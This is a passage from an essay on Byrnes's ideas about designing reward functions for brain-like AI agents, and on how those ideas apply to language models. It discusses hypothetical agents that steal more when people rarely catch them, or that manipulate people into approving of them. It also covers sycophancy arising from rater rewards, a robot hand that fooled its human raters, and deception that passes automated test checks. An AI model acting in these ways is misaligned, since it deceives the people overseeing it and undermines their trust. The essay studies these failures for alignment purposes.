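Byrnes would use detectors for things like human speech to decide whom the agent cares about, and tune it to care only about people. The agent would treat animals well because people want that, so the treatment of animals would depend on how much people care about it. Byrnes adds that people mostly do want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice.

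He also worries about what happens to approval reward when one side becomes far more powerful. Consider a robot with no sympathy, for which disapproval has a reward of −2. If people catch three thefts in four, the average reward for taking a toy is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the robot steals 27% of the time. If it becomes clever enough that they catch only one in a hundred, the average reward rises to 0.98 and it steals 88% of the time, even though its reward function hasn't changed. A still more powerful agent could get approval by manipulating people into adoring it.

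Byrnes argues both sides of this in a dialogue with himself. The hopeful side replies that approval reward also produces pride. People try to live up to the standards of someone who will never find out what they did, even a cartoon character, and they can't gain that approval by brainwashing the character. The other side answers that people with unchecked power do start to behave badly, so pride may need regular contact with people who could object. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in agents with the right kind of setup. A robot's good behaviour while people can still catch it is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would behave when they can't.

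An agent with sympathy reward but no approval reward would act on how people seem to feel (V), not on what they want. If giving the toy back raises a child's V to 1 and a drug raises it to 2, the agent gives her the drug. Byrnes expects a powerful agent of this kind to put everyone on a heroin drip or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. He thinks approval reward restrains this in people by making them respect one another's preferences and follow norms. On his account of psychopathy, low arousal weakens both rewards, so a designer who took callousness to be only a lack of sympathy would add sympathy reward and leave out approval reward.

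He argues that a suitable balance should exist. With no sympathy reward, sympathy has no effect, and with an enormous amount, nothing else matters, so somewhere in between sympathy should matter without taking over. He doesn't know where that range is and admits that the argument is not airtight. In Sanyal's toy tasks, the weight needed for helping changed with the length of the task and the supply of energy, so a balance that works in training may not hold in a world that the agent itself has transformed.

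His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that wants to understand the situation and tell people the truth about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He would start from modified human social instincts and add a strong dislike of being confused. This agent should come to admire people who explain things well, and approval reward should then make it proud of doing so itself. He prefers this to rewarding the agent directly when people approve of its honesty, because seeming honest earns the same approval and is easier to learn. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the others seem worse.

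### Brain-like agents and language models

Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* is about reinforcement learning agents, which were prominent in the 2010s when they learned to play Atari games and Go. Large language models then became dominant, but he expects the field to return to agents that learn mainly from reward.

A language model gets much of its social behaviour from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text that people have written. It can therefore write like someone who minds other people's distress without ever being rewarded for their welfare. Without a social reward, it would be less indifferent than an agent that learned everything from reward. It might still have the other faults. For example, a model that can describe anyone's feelings when asked may not take them into account while it carries out a task, which would be a low s with a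 normal a.

Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes the two kinds of system more alike. Some of the reward comes from people's ratings of its answers, or from a second model trained to predict those ratings. This resembles approval reward, because an answer that pleases the rater scores well whether or not it is good for him. Byrnes expects sycophancy from any agent that seeks approval in the moment. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI described a similar failure in a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging the video thought it had succeeded.

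Other rewards come from automatic checks, for example on whether a program passes its tests. Such a check contains no social term, so unless the developer adds a penalty, it gives the same reward to a model that solved the problem honestly and to one that deceived somebody along the way. The more of a model's training uses such rewards, the more relevant Byrnes's concern about reward functions becomes. We would need experiments on language models, rather than studies of psychopathy, to learn how much of the caution the model learned from human text would survive.

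The learning diagnosis also applies differently to a language model, which usually does not update its weights while people are using it. It therefore learns nothing lasting from a user's distress unless the developer later trains it on the conversation. Changing the reward function has no effect on the model until training resumes. A brain-like agent would keep learning, so it could correct its values but could also lose good ones.

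Some tests designed for people are easier to adapt to machines than others. A commenter on Berg's post pointed out that reaction-time tasks, such as the dot task, probably do not work for machines, and that an elaborate story works only if the experimenter can tell whether the system has detected that it is made up. The reminder test from the toy example is easier to adapt. An engineer can give a model the same task thousands of times, with and without a question about how the people involved will feel, and compare its behavior. If the model behaves much better after the question, its s is probably low. Since the question may also hint at what the engineer wants, she should include a neutral question of the same length for comparison.
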